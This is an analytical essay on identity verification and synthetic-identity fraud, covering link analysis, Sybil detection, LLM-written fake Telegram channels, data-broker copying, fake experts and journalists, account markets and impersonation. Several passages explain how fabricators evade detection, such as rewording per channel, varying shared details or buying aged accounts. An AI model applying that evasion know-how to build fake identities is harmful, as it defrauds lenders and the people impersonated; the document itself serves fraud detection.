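To answer queries about everyone, an issuer must keep records on everyone, and governments can use those records for other purposes. In comments to the Social Security Administration (SSA), the privacy group EPIC and other organisations describe a May 2025 agreement to share Social Security records with the Department of Homeland Security. The department uses the records in a system that checks people's citizenship and immigration status, and it was rebuilding that system to check many people at once. People had given SSA this information so they could work and receive benefits.

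The companies that use eCBSV also pose risks. SSA audits them to make sure that applicants consented. In 2025 it extended the deadline for a bank's first audit from three years to five if the bank uses the service through another company. In its filing, SSA reported a previous violation rate of 8% and called this acceptable.

Signed credentials can be considerably more private, since the bank need not contact the issuer and the applicant can withhold details the bank does not need. But if the applicant's phone presents the same signature everywhere, two companies that compare records can tell that they share a customer. The issuer can prevent this by giving the phone a batch of single-use credentials, or the phone can use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that it holds a valid signature without revealing the signature. More privacy makes fraud harder to investigate, because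 a bank that cannot connect two uses of a credential cannot tell that one person is behind both.

### Lent and sold credentials

The signature on the random number shows that someone unlocked the right phone, but not who did it. If the phone was stolen, its owner will probably report the theft, and the issuer can then revoke the credential, but an owner who has rented out the phone has no reason to report anything.

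A photograph in the credential makes it harder to lend, because a clerk can compare it with the face of the person at the counter. Online, the bank has to rely on an image or video from the applicant's own device. Personhood credentials would be easier to lend, since they would not show the website a photograph. Limiting each person to one would limit how many are for sale, but some people would still accept a modest payment for a credential they rarely use.

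If someone lends their licence to an impersonator, neither a "yes" from SSA nor a valid signature can reveal the impersonation. The bank may have a better chance of noticing if the impersonator uses the same phone number, address or device with several people's licences.

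## The case for comparing identities with one another

If an impersonator applies to a bank with ten rented driving licences and gives the same phone number each time, every application may pass on its own, but the shared number gives the bank a good reason to look at them together.

The fourth view is that banks should compare every applicant with the others. A single invented person may look perfect, but someone who invents thousands has to reuse something, such as a phone, an address, a computer or a way of writing. So the bank also looks for similarities between applicants who should have nothing to do with each other, which fraud investigators call link analysis.

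AI makes comparing identities with one another more attractive in one respect. When a convincing life story costs almost nothing to produce, fabricators are likely to invent more people, and with each one they are more likely to reuse a detail that the comparison could catch.

### How link analysis works

A bank could carry out link analysis in five steps:

1. Build a graph, which is a network of points and lines. Each applicant is a point, and so is each phone number, address, device and bank account. A line joins each applicant to every detail they use.
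2. Discount links that are common for innocent reasons. Families share addresses, and students share a university's internet connection.
3. Find groups of applicants who still have many links among them.
4. Score each group by how unusual its links would be among unrelated honest people.
5. Have a person review the worst-scoring groups, and ask their members for more evidence if necessary.

*Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns* (2026) defines the fan-out of a detail as the number of people who use it. Fraud rings tend to produce a high fan-out, for example by using one device for many accounts. But fan-out is hard to interpret without knowing what the detail is. Two people who share a phone number are probably a couple, while fifty could be a fraud ring or the residents of a homeless shelter who all give the front desk's number.

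Suppose six people, A to F, apply to the bank in one week. A and B give the same phone number. B, C and D apply from the same laptop. E and F share a second phone number, but F is our 34-year-old applicant and E is the brother she lives with.

The bank discounts the phone that E and F share, because they have the same surname and address. That leaves A, B, C and D. A has nothing in common with C or D, but the graph connects them through B. This group is fairly dense, because four of its six possible pairs share a detail.

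To score the applicants, we assume that 1% of honest applicants share a phone number with an applicant outside their household and 0.5% share a device with one. Among fabricated applicants, 20% share a phone number and 20% share a device. As before, 1 applicant in 100 is fabricated, and we treat the two kinds of link as independent. These figures are illustrative.

| Applicant | Suspicious links | Odds that the applicant is real |
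|---|---|---|
| A | Phone | about 6 to 1 |
| B | Phone and device | about 1 to 8 |
| C and D | Device | about 3 to 1 |
| E and F | None | about 150 to 1 |

An applicant with one link is more likely to be real than fabricated, but B, who has both, is probably fabricated. This makes the other three look more suspicious than they do in the table, since each shares something with B. The bank should review all four. It might find that they all work at the same restaurant, that B, C and D applied from the restaurant's laptop, and that A and B gave the restaurant's phone number. The two links would then have a single innocent cause, and multiplying their weights would overstate the evidence.

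### A ring of 7,000 invented people

In February 2013, US prosecutors charged eighteen people over a ring that had allegedly invented more than 7,000 people and used them to get over 25,000 credit cards. *Eighteen People Charged In International, $200 Million Credit Card Fraud Scam*, a press release from the US Attorney's Office for New Jersey, puts the confirmed losses at more than $200 million, or nearly $29,000 for each invented person. The Department of Justice later reported that two of the eighteen had pleaded guilty and been sentenced to six months and one year in prison.

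The ring reused addresses, companies and shops across its invented people. It received their post at more than 1,800 houses, flats and post office boxes. It set up dozens of sham companies that supposedly employed these people or belonged to them, and that sent false credit histories to the credit bureaus. To turn the cards into cash, the ring charged them at its own companies and at cooperating shops, including several jewellers. Investigators traced $60 million through 169 bank accounts that belonged to the defendants, the companies and the shops.

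The addresses alone might not have looked strange, because on average only about four identities used each one, no more than a family. The money is more revealing because whatever the 7,000 invented people borrow has to reach the same few real people, however different the identities are from one another. Generative AI does not change that. But a lender can only follow the money after it has approved the card.

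The press release does not explain what first made investigators suspicious, and they had worked for more than 18 months before the arrests. The case is good evidence that a large ring leaves many links, but much weaker evidence that a bank would notice them in time.

The Federal Reserve's 2019 paper on detection advises lenders to look for such links across all their accounts. One warning sign is a group of authorized users who appear on the same accounts but share neither a surname nor a city. Dozens of authorized users on one card may be synthetic identities borrowing each other's credit history. If a lender mistakes a bust-out for an ordinary credit loss, the unpaid debt disappears from the credit file after seven years, and the fraudster can use the identity again. This is sensible advice from people in the industry, but the paper does not measure how many synthetic identities this approach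 would catch.

### When linked applicants are honest

A much larger test of link analysis came during the pandemic, though it targeted loan fraud in general. The US Small Business Administration's (SBA) Office of Inspector General looked for shared details among emergency loans that the SBA had approved by the end of July 2020. It found $62.7 billion in loans to applicants who shared an internet address, email address, bank account or business address. Each shared detail appeared on between 2 and 245 loans.

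A later white paper by the SBA Office of Inspector General (2023) also relied on link analysis and estimated that 34% of this lending was potentially fraudulent. The SBA objected that only 12% had gone to borrowers who were past due and had not made any payments, and that most of those were probably real businesses that had closed or could not pay. According to Good Morning America, the SBA's own review of its pandemic lending first identified more than $400 billion worth investigating, and the agency eventually concluded that about $36 billion was likely fraud.

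The SBA was defending its own record, so its figure may be too low. But if it is roughly right, about nine-tenths of the money that looked suspicious at first had gone to borrowers who were probably honest. A bank that skipped the fifth step and rejected everyone with a suspicious link could turn away many honest applicants.

### Groups of fake accounts

Social networks have studied this problem for longer than most, because one operator can register thousands of accounts. Researchers call such accounts Sybils. *Detecting Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks at the Time of Registrations* (Yuan, Miao and colleagues, 2019) describes Ianus, a system that the Chinese network WeChat used every day. Ianus compared the registration details of new accounts and built a graph in which Sybils had many links to each other while honest users had few or none. It flagged about 400,000 of every million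 new accounts, and WeChat's security team judged more than 96% of these flags correct. An error rate of 4% would still mean 16,000 honest accounts flagged for every million registrations.

Detection depends on which links between accounts are compared. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* studied 650,000 fake accounts on Renren, another Chinese network. Most of them had not befriended each other, so they were missed by detectors that looked for the tight groups earlier researchers had expected Sybils to form. But the accounts did act together, so a detector might have found them through their activity rather than their lists of friends.

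These studies are now out of date, because language models can give each account its own writing style. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, tested how much difference this makes. They copied real messages from up to 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging service, and added 20 propaganda campaigns written by a language model to the copy, so they knew exactly which channels were fake. Nothing was posted on Telegram itself. Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 invented channels that imitated the styles of real ones. Each fake channel had ten ordinary posts a day as cover and one to four more promoting a fictional claim.

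Antonakaki and Ioannidis scored five detectors by the chance that each would rank a random fake channel as more suspicious than a random real one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

| What the detector compares | Where it works | Where it gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts: perfect | Each channel rewords the claim: 0.36–0.53 |
| Links to web pages | Shared link: perfect | No shared link: no use |
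| Timing | Posts within five minutes: 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours: 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar words | Reworded claims about a named organisation: mostly 0.86–0.93 | Vague claims without names: 0.74–0.80 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day: 1.00 | One a day: 0.87–0.94 |

Comparing meanings worked surprisingly well. It found every campaign that posted four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. But the scores for quieter campaigns overstate how well it worked. On average, the detector's ten most suspicious channels included at most one of the ten fakes. To catch 80% of the fakes in the hardest campaign, the detector also had to flag about 17% of the real channels. It mainly misflagged channels that repeat the same news agencies or state media, so it flagged 30% of the channels in one political group and none in another.

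The language model in this test, Qwen2.5-72B, is much weaker than today's best models. But the fake channels had only two weeks of history, which a bank or a social network could have treated as suspicious.

*Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) looked for coordinated fake accounts on a platform where AI agents post. It flagged 115,232 of 174,458 accounts, and a manual check of 200 found that 94% were correct. Most were flagged for posting several times within a second or two, or for publishing nearly identical text. A search for groups of accounts that posted to the same thread within five seconds caught only 27. Many operators had apparently made little effort to hide, so the result shows that careless operators remain common but is a poor guide to careful ones.

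*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites studies of careful operators whose coordinated accounts vary the intervals between their posts and adapt their language to the communities they imitate. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect groups of AI agents to do this continuously with very little human help. According to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), the components of such swarms are emerging, but nobody has shown that fully autonomous swarms are widely used.

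### What generated people may have in common

If one program writes life stories for thousands of fake identities, those identities may have similar wording, the same few names, and photographs with the same lighting or background, as well as a shared phone number. Their accounts may also become active at the same hours. The life stories can overlap too. Chen and Kumar's invented people each drew on an average of 29 of the same 30 originals, so any two of them had most of their sources in common.

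The evidence is best for wording. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulation in which a language model ran 100 channels modelled on real ones. A simple program based on short sequences of characters scored 0.96 on the same scale at distinguishing the model's posts from the real channels' posts. That is useful for recognising AI text, but similar wording doesn't prove that two identities belong to the same person, because different people can use the same model. If our applicant and a stranger both ask a chatbot to improve their covering letters, the results may share the same habits of phrasing.

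When everyone in the simulation wrote with one model, link analysis stopped working. A typical honest channel was about 40 times as similar to its neighbours as in the real data, by the measure that compares meanings. The detector had to flag more than half of the honest channels to catch 80% of the fakes. The simulation exaggerates the present danger, because real people use many different models and write some things themselves. The fakes in the simulation also published about four times as much cover material as before. But as more honest people write with AI, similar wording will become weaker evidence of a common author.

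Varied instructions seem to remove surface traces fairly easily. In the Telegram test, asking the model to write in a different borrowed voice for each channel was enough to defeat the search for identical text. Using several models would presumably hide similarities of style even better, but Antonakaki and Ioannidis did not test this. The shared message remained, because every channel in a campaign had to promote the same claim. A bank can't count on a shared message, since 7,000 invented borrowers have no reason to say the same thing.

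Interaction may instead make AI accounts more alike. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) mentions research in which interacting language-model agents developed shared conventions and biases without being instructed to.

Some traces are visible only across a whole group. Suppose 30% of honest applicants have a degree, but a generator gives one to 38% of the applicants it invents, an error of about the size that Selvam and Ghosh found in their generator. Among 1,000 generated applicants, we would expect 380 degrees instead of 300, far too many to be a coincidence. But if those 1,000 are scattered among 99,000 honest applicants, we would expect 30,080 degrees instead of 30,000, which is well within normal variation. So this kind of trace can help a bank confirm a group it has already found, but not find one in the first place.

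Combining several weak signals may help more than relying on one. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes FraudSquad, a system that looks for fake reviewers who post at the same times and write in similar AI-generated language. Honest customers may match other reviewers in timing or language, but they are less likely to match the same people in both.

Phones, devices and postal addresses are harder to vary than prose because they depend on physical things that a language model cannot generate. Schroeder and colleagues argue that detection will never be foolproof, so it should aim to make deception more expensive and riskier. This seems a reasonable aim, but it may not deter the most profitable fraud, since a fraudster can easily afford a separate phone for an invented borrower that brings in nearly $29,000.

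### Pooling data between banks

A ring can also hide its links by spreading its identities across many banks. Suppose it uses each address for four identities, and each identity applies to one of 50 banks chosen at random. Two or more of the four would apply to the same bank for only about 12% of the addresses. If the banks pooled their data, they would see all four identities for every address.

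In *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces*, Bourla (2026) simulated a way for institutions to pool data without exchanging customers' details. Each one describes a customer's device by its model, browser, screen size and similar features, then converts the description into a code that is very hard to reverse. The same description always gives the same code, so when one institution confirms a fraud, the others can recognise the device.

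Bourla divided real online payments among several imaginary institutions. The test period included 300 fraudulent payments by rings that used one device with many cards. When the institutions shared the codes, they caught a higher percentage of these payments than when each relied only on its own history. The gain was 1.4 percentage points with two institutions and 2.7 points with ten.

The gain was small mainly because institutions confirmed fraud too late. Even when an institution confirmed each fraud within a day, 78% of the rings' payments happened before anyone had confirmed the ring. With a week's delay, this rose to 89%. Sharing gave no benefit when rings changed devices.

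Synthetic customers may pay their bills for years before a bust-out, which gives banks far longer to notice a link than they have with card thieves. But since no victim complains, confirming the fraud may take years too. Banks could share suspicions before confirming them, and would probably catch more rings, but an honest customer whom one bank wrongly suspected might then have trouble at all of them.

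Banks also need legal permission to share. In the United States, section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets participating financial institutions exchange customer information to combat money laundering and terrorist financing. The Federal Reserve reports that many banks are still reluctant. They worry about privacy, security, their reputations and revealing too much to competitors. Smaller banks probably have the most to gain from sharing, because they see fewer applications and may have less technology of their own.

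### One fake aimed at one target

Link analysis depends on scale, and its accuracy on small groups is uncertain. *TRAVELFRAUDBENCH* (2026) introduces test data for travel industry fraud, partly because the usual public datasets cannot be used to measure how detection worsens as fraud rings get smaller.

Comparing identities with one another reveals almost nothing about a single careful fake. In the example with six applicants, E and F had no suspicious links, which raised the odds that each was real only from 99 to 1 to about 150 to 1. The increase is small because, under the example's assumptions, 64% of fabricated applicants would also have no suspicious links. A fraudster who spends three years on one synthetic borrower, or an impersonator who targets one person's savings, can use a phone, a device and an address that appear nowhere else in the bank's files, as nearly all honest applicants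 do.

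## Whether the sources are independent and whether a past can be manufactured

If a fraudster gives a synthetic borrower its own phone, device and address, a bank can judge that borrower only by the records about it. How much those records prove depends on who could add to or change them and whether they are as old as they look.

### Who can write to each source

Most sources are only partly open to an applicant. The table shows, for six kinds of source, who has to accept an invented person's entry and whether the entry can look older than it is.

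| Source | Who has to accept the entry | Can it look older than it is? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal websites and social profiles | Nobody | Yes on a website, where the owner chooses the dates. Social networks record when an account opened, but people sell old accounts. |
| Press mentions | A journalist or editor | Rarely, because the publisher dates the article |
| Data brokers | Whoever supplies the broker | As easily as in the sources the broker uses |
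| Credit files | A lender | Partly, if an authorized user takes on an older account's history |
| Phone and utility accounts | The company, which mainly wants payment | Rarely, because the company records the start date |
| Government registers | An official | Only through a mistake or a corrupt official |

Government registers are the hardest records to get a fake identity into, and some checks query them directly. According to the *GOV.UK One Login privacy notice*, the British government's sign-in service sends an applicant's passport or driving licence details to the office that issued the document, which checks them against its records.

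In 2026 ACAMS, a membership organisation for financial crime specialists, quoted one specialist as calling documentary identification "essentially useless". It still recommends checking applicants against government registers, credit bureaus and phone companies, because matching records in several independent databases are much harder for a fraudster to create. That is true of government registers, but a patient fraudster can build records with credit bureaus and phone companies by opening accounts and paying the bills on time.

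Good Practice Guide 45, the British government's *How to prove and verify someone's identity*, has one rule about sources that applicants can add records to. If an organisation asks applicants questions that only the right person should be able to answer, the answers must come from a source where "the claimed identity should not be able to create false records". The guide has no such rule for activity history, which can include sign-ins to an online shop that never checked who the customer was.

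The guide's definition of independence is also rather weak. Its most thorough fraud check requires more than one "independent" source, but a source counts as independent if it belongs to another organisation or to a separate part of the one doing the check. Two companies that got their data from the same place could both qualify.

### When one data broker counts as several sources

A data broker collects information about people from many places and sells access to it. The British government's *Using data brokers as authoritative sources under GPG 45* (2025) allows companies that check identities to count one broker as several authoritative sources, even in a single request, as long as the information is "distinct and able to be verified".

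The government's example is someone with a mortgage at one bank and a credit card at another. A credit reference agency (the British term for a credit bureau) may be able to see both accounts. The two banks dealt with the customer separately, so it would be odd to ignore one account just because the same agency reported both.

Two genuine bank accounts can be much weaker evidence than they seem, because the banks may not have made separate decisions. The second bank probably looked at a credit file that the first had helped to build. As an illustration, suppose each bank has an account for 90% of real applicants and 5% of synthetic ones. If the banks were independent, finding both accounts would multiply the odds that the applicant is real by 18 × 18, or 324. But suppose a synthetic customer who has got past one bank has a 60% chance of getting past the other, because the credit file now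 looks good. Then 3% of synthetic applicants have both accounts, against 81% of real ones, and the odds rise by a factor of only 27.

One mistake by a broker can also affect both answers. If the broker has merged our 34-year-old applicant's records with those of another woman with the same name, the mortgage and the card may both belong to the other woman.

The government expects companies that use a broker to justify that choice to auditors, particularly by showing that the broker's information is accurate and up to date. An address can be accurate and up to date even if two databases got it from the same application form. The post explains the 2024 version of the guide, but services certified under the government's new framework will have to follow *How to check someone's identity (1.0)* (2026).

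Finding shared origins requires knowing where the data came from. The UK government asked brokers in its *Data Brokers Call for Views Questions* (2025) whether they keep a record of their sources, "including original sources", and if not, why not. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, advises buyers of marketing data in *Organisations using marketing services of data brokers* to ask who compiled the data and whether it came directly from the individuals. These would be good questions for a bank to ask too.

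Some overlap between sources is easy to see. A privacy notice that Equifax publishes jointly with other British credit reference agencies lists public records, such as court judgments, among the sources they all use. If three agencies report the same judgment, the bank has only one original source, the court. Yet commercial products often count how many sources confirm a person's details. GBG, which sells identity checks, has a "dual match" product that gives its best result only when at least two sources confirm the details.

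### Finding copies by their mistakes

Researchers who combine databases have a method for detecting copying when nobody will say where the data came from. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) gives an example in which five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. One source is right about all five. Another has several errors, and two more copied from it and added a few errors of their own. A majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong.

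Dong and colleagues noticed that a fact usually has one true value but many possible false ones. Two careful sources will often agree on the truth independently, but they will rarely make the same mistake independently. If a credit bureau and a data broker both list our applicant's employer correctly, we learn little about whether one copied the other. If both have the same unusual misspelling, probably one copied the other or both copied a third source.

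Their model uses three numbers: the chance ε that a source gets a fact wrong, the number n of possible wrong values, and the chance c that a copier copies any particular value. For each fact, the probabilities are:

| What two sources give | If independent | If one copies the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same true value | (1 − ε)² | c(1 − ε) + (1 − c)(1 − ε)² |
| The same false value | ε²/n | cε + (1 − c)ε²/n |
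| Different values | the remainder, P | (1 − c)P |

In a test on real data, Dong and colleagues initially set ε to 0.2, n to 100 and c to 0.8. With these values, a shared true value multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.2, a shared false value multiplies them by about 400, and a disagreement divides them by 5. A shared error is weaker evidence of copying when both sources are often wrong. In an example from *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015), two sources that are each right only a fifth of the time name the same wrong state capital, which multiplies the odds of copying by about 49.

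The method requires knowing which values are false, but working that out requires knowing which sources copied. The program therefore starts with a guess, gives less weight to sources that seem to be copies, takes a new vote on each fact, and repeats. In the example with five sources, the program first estimated an 87% chance that two honest sources were dependent, because they agreed on three employers. The estimate fell to 18% after the program had classified those three as true.

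The real data came from 877 online bookshops that listed computer science books and their authors. In a sample of 100 books, a majority vote among the shops gave the right authors for 71%, while the best version of the method reached 89%. Of the 2,916 pairs of shops with at least ten books in common, 508 (about one in six) were probably dependent. Bookshops differ from credit bureaus, but data brokers have the same reason to copy, since copying costs less than collecting the facts.

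### Why the method struggles with invented people

An invented person has no true address, so no honest source can contradict the false one. If every database that lists her gives 14 Elm Road, the program will treat that address as correct. Each invented detail the databases share then counts as a shared truth, which multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, instead of as a shared error, which multiplies them by 400. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes a similar problem with real data: the method stops working when sources copy from a good source, because they have few mistakes to share.

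Each agreement raises the odds of copying only slightly, but twenty in a row would multiply them by 38, so a history can also be suspicious because its records agree too consistently. A fabricator can bring the factor back to about 1 by making the two records disagree on two of the twenty facts.

The method also compares whole databases. A phone company and a credit bureau are independent for almost all of their customers, and a few invented customers will hardly change how similar the two databases look. Only an invented person's records are dependent, because all the details came from one author.

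Dong and colleagues tested deliberate falsification too, though about facts that honest sources also reported. They simulated 25 sources, only five of them independent, and added falsifiers who all gave the same false value for one fact. When the falsifiers copied all their other values from one another, even 1,000 of them could not get the program to accept the false value. But when they copied only half of their other values and filled in the rest at random, they looked independent, and six were enough. If they all copied a source that was right about everything else, four could change one fact, but changing five took more than 700. Inventing a person is easier for falsifiers than any of these cases, because no honest source contradicts them.

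The survey describes later work that looks at when sources update their data as well as what they contain. If a 34-year-old woman first appears in a phone company's records, a broker's file and two social networks within the same month, the timing may show that the records have a common origin even if their details don't.

### Invented experts and journalists

The clearest public examples of sources confirming one another come from the British press. In January 2026, *Named*, by Waugh (2026) of the journalism trade publication Press Gazette, listed more than 50 apparently fake experts who had appeared over 1,000 times in newspapers, magazines and websites. The people behind these experts mostly want newspapers to link to a company's website, which raises it in search results. Three related home-improvement companies had more than 20 of the experts, and Press Gazette collected over 500 stories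 based on press releases from one of the companies.

A month later, *Faces of fakery* (Waugh and Ponsford, 2026) reported on 250 articles that quoted experts, 50 from each of five national titles. In 24 of them, or about 10%, the expert did not exist, could not be traced or was unnamed. Press Gazette chose titles that had published such experts before, so the figure is not an estimate for the whole press. Press Gazette also removed one person from its list of questionable experts after the company she spoke for defended her experience and said it had not supplied a photograph that had aroused suspicion.

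Barbara Santini was supposedly a London psychologist. Newspapers and magazines including Vogue, the Telegraph and The Sun quoted her for years, usually after she answered a journalist's request on a service that matches journalists with sources. Anyone who looked her up would have found her earlier quotations, a profile on a sex-toy company's website, and a page saying she had an Oxford degree. All of it came either from Santini's side or from journalists who had already believed her.

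Waugh (2025), in *Virtual reality*, describes checks that did not rely on this material. Santini was not on the UK's professional registers of psychologists, said she could not take calls, and sent no proof of her qualifications. One matching service had already closed her account over doubts about her credentials and login location. Two months later, Waugh (2025) stated in *Journalists are adding extra checks to keep ahead of the fake experts* that Santini did not exist.

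Articles by "Margaux Blanchard", a freelance journalist, began to appear in April 2025. At least six publications carried them, including Wired and Business Insider. Tobitt (2025) reports in *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles* that she used links to earlier articles to win over new editors. Other outlets followed up her Wired story about couples who marry inside online games, and their coverage made the story's subjects look more real.

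Blanchard made the mistake of offering the editor Jacob Furedi a story about Gravemont, supposedly a former mining town in Colorado. Furedi could find no such town. When he asked for the public records requests she said she had made, she ignored the question. Press Gazette then searched for the people in her published articles and could not trace many of them.

Wired had discovered the problem by accident months earlier. Tobitt's *Wired says 'AI-written' story did not have 'proper fact-check process'* reports that Blanchard could not give the magazine enough information for its payment system and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. A suspicious editor ran the article through two AI-detection programs, and both judged it likely to be human work. Wired withdrew it only after looking more closely at the details. An editor at another magazine made up an example to show what a good pitch would look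 like, and Blanchard promised to interview the invented person.

One editor who had turned Blanchard down early on admitted that he might have accepted her if he had seen her articles in well-known publications. Six bylines therefore shouldn't be counted as six independent confirmations, because later editors may rely on earlier publications' decisions. Suppose that each publication's own checks would let through one invented writer in five. About one in 15,600 would get into all six if every publication did its own checks, but one in five would if the last five relied on the first.

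A long record does not solve this problem. *Four Financial Journalists Accused of Being Fake AI-Generated Puppets That Shill Crypto* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises another Press Gazette investigation, into four apparently invented writers with more than 1,000 articles between them in outlets such as Forbes and HuffPost. They had promoted a cryptocurrency project that collapsed in 2017, so some of the articles probably predate today's generative AI. Their photographs were stock pictures or probably AI-generated, and one writer's old website shared an address with a public relations company. A managing partner at the company denied that its employees ran the profiles.

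Most of these people were exposed by sources they could not edit, such as a professional register, a payment system and a map of Colorado. That supports the view that such sources are better evidence than any number of profiles and press mentions. But these are only the cases somebody noticed. Emma-Elizabeth Byrne, a publishing director who gave a conference talk on how websites create fake authors, told Press Gazette that the best profiles are very hard to tell from real ones.

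### Backdating, buying and waiting

A fabricator who needs an older history must put a false date on a record, buy an account that someone else opened long ago, or open an account now and wait.

Backdating works only where the fabricator controls the date. A hoaxer later claimed to be behind Blanchard, though Tobitt (2025) treats the claim with great scepticism in *AI hoaxer, a fake X account and the case of Margaux Blanchard*. The hoaxer had previously talked about creating backdated articles and false archive references for an art group that never existed. A bank can catch backdating by relying on dates that someone else recorded, such as the day a web archive first saved a page. Blanchard's X account failed this kind of test because it appeared only after Press Gazette had exposed her.

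Buying an account gets round that defence, because the platform's own record of its age is true. Beluri, Stivala and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts*, found 38,253 accounts for sale on 11 public marketplaces between February and June 2024. The median asking price was $157, but it varied widely by platform:

| Platform | Median asking price |
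|---|---|
| Facebook | $14 |
| X | $17 |
| Instagram | $298 |
| TikTok | $755 |
| YouTube | $759 |

Buyers are probably paying for followers more than for age. Over 70% of the accounts whose profiles the team could inspect were less than three and a half years old, so someone who wanted a ten-year history would have had far fewer accounts to choose from. An old account also comes with its former owner's posts and contacts, which may not fit the new identity.

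Asking prices are a poor guide to what people pay. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) counted 25,404 listings on one marketplace, with a total asking price of $366.7 million. It found amounts for only 1,590 sales, which totaled $1.16 million, or about $730 each. Many other sales presumably happen in private. An earlier study of the same marketplace found 3,112 listings between 2019 and 2021, so the trade seems to have grown.

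*SecuritySnack*, a report from the internet security company DomainTools, describes websites that claim to sell "aged" accounts and accounts that have already passed an identity check. If those claims are true, someone can buy an account with a history or one that another organisation has already verified.

New accounts cost almost nothing. Most platforms send a code by text message to confirm that a new user has a phone number, and vendors with large banks of SIM cards will receive the code for a fee. Researchers at Cambridge track these fees in the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which covers more than 500 platforms in 197 countries, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025). The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025:

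| Country | Price of one text-message verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID, so regulation can apparently make fake accounts more expensive. When the team tried to verify US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large provider and more than 90% with another.

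At these prices, a bank learns almost nothing from seeing that an applicant has recent profiles on several networks. The profiles may not even be independent evidence, because one SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. But paying for a verification only gets someone a new account, which then has to age.

### What it costs to wait

Suppose a synthetic identity costs $50 to set up and $20 a month to maintain, mostly for labor. After 36 months, it has cost $770. If software does most of that labor and the monthly cost falls to $2, the total is $122. Each identity still takes three years to build a history, but thousands can be built at the same time.

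Confirmed losses in the largest known ring were about $28,600 per invented person. The table compares this with the two costs, which are illustrative.

| | $20 a month | $2 a month |
|---|---|---|
| One identity for three years | $770 | $122 |
| 7,000 identities for three years | $5.4 million | $854,000 |
| Share that must succeed to cover the cost, at $28,600 each | 1 in 37 | 1 in 234 |

Even without AI, waiting was therefore cheap compared with the possible gain. The savings from AI matter most when the checks are good. If a bank stops 99 of every 100 synthetic identities and the other one brings in $28,600, the average gain is $286 per identity. A fabricator would lose money spending $770 on each identity but make a profit spending $122. AI could therefore make fraud worthwhile against checks that used to deter it, even if it did not help any identity pass them.

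The $28,600 is only a rough guide to what a success is worth. It is the lenders' loss, not the ring's profit, and it is an average over all 7,000 identities, including any that never got a loan. The costs leave out interest, sham companies and the risk of prison.

A rule that requires three years of history can still delay a fraud ring, but only once. If the ring starts 100 identities every month, then after three years it will have 100 ready every month, with 3,600 others always building up their history.

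The $2 figure may be too low for an identity that needs its own phone number. City AM's magazine editor, Steve Dinneen, traced "Joseph Wales", a supposedly American freelance writer, to a man in Nairobi who paid $3.99 a month for a US number. At that rate, the number alone would cost about $144 over three years. Ten identities could share one number for 40 cents a month each, but any lender that received applications from several of them could link them through it.

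## Why a consistent history does not stop impersonation

An impersonator uses a history that already exists, so he doesn't have to spend years building one, as the maker of a synthetic identity may spend three. If he applies to the bank with our 34-year-old applicant's real details, the credit bureau, the electricity company, her employer and the Social Security Administration can all confirm them. Longer and more consistent records make his application look better.

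The British guide *How to prove and verify someone's identity* warns that a database record can show that someone exists, but not that the applicant is that person.

### One result, two likelihood ratios

The earlier odds calculation compared real people with fabricated ones. To include impersonation, suppose the bank receives 10,000 applications, of which 9,800 are genuine, 100 use crude synthetic identities, and 100 come from impersonators who know everything in their victims' records. As before, the bank asks five independent sources. Each confirms a real person's details with probability 0.9 and a crude fake's with probability 0.2. These figures are illustrative.

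| Applicants | Applications | Confirmed by all five sources |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 9,800 | 5,787 |
| Crude synthetic identities | 100 | 0.03 |
| Impersonators | 100 | 59 |

If all five sources confirm an application, the odds that the person named on it exists are about 183,000 to 1, but the odds that this person sent it are only 98 to 1. The odds that the named person sent it were 49 to 1 before the checks, and they doubled only because the checks removed the synthetic identities. The checks did not change the ratio of genuine applicants to impersonators, which was 98 to 1 from the start.

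Each confirmation therefore has two likelihood ratios. As evidence that the person is real and not a crude fake, its ratio is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. As evidence that the applicant is that person and not an impersonator, its ratio is 0.9/0.9, or 1, so asking more sources would not help detect impersonation.

The second ratio is higher when the impersonator knows less. A thief who has only our applicant's purse may not know where she works, and could fail a check with her employer. But the ratio can fall below 1. Someone who has stolen her credit report can give the address the bureau has on file, while she may give a new one that the bureau doesn't have yet. If each source confirmed impersonators 95% of the time, five confirmations would slightly lower the odds that the applicant was genuine.

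The British guide defines its levels of confidence partly by what an impersonator knows. Low confidence protects against strangers. Medium confidence also protects against people with private information, such as someone in human resources at the victim's employer. High confidence adds protection against friends and family.

### Questions that only the right person should be able to answer

In knowledge-based verification, an organisation asks the applicant questions drawn from her records, such as how much she pays each month for her car, and assumes that only she can answer them.

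The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used this method for Get Transcript, an online service that let people download their past tax information. Koskinen (2015) described the process to the Senate in *Written Testimony of Commissioner Koskinen on Unauthorized Attempts to Access Taxpayer Data*. A taxpayer entered a Social Security number, birth date, filing status, home address and email address. After the taxpayer typed in a code sent to that email address, the system asked several questions about topics such as mortgage payments.

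The code did almost nothing to stop an impersonator, because it went to whatever email address the applicant had just supplied. The questions were the only other check, and criminals had already collected many of the answers from other organisations' data.

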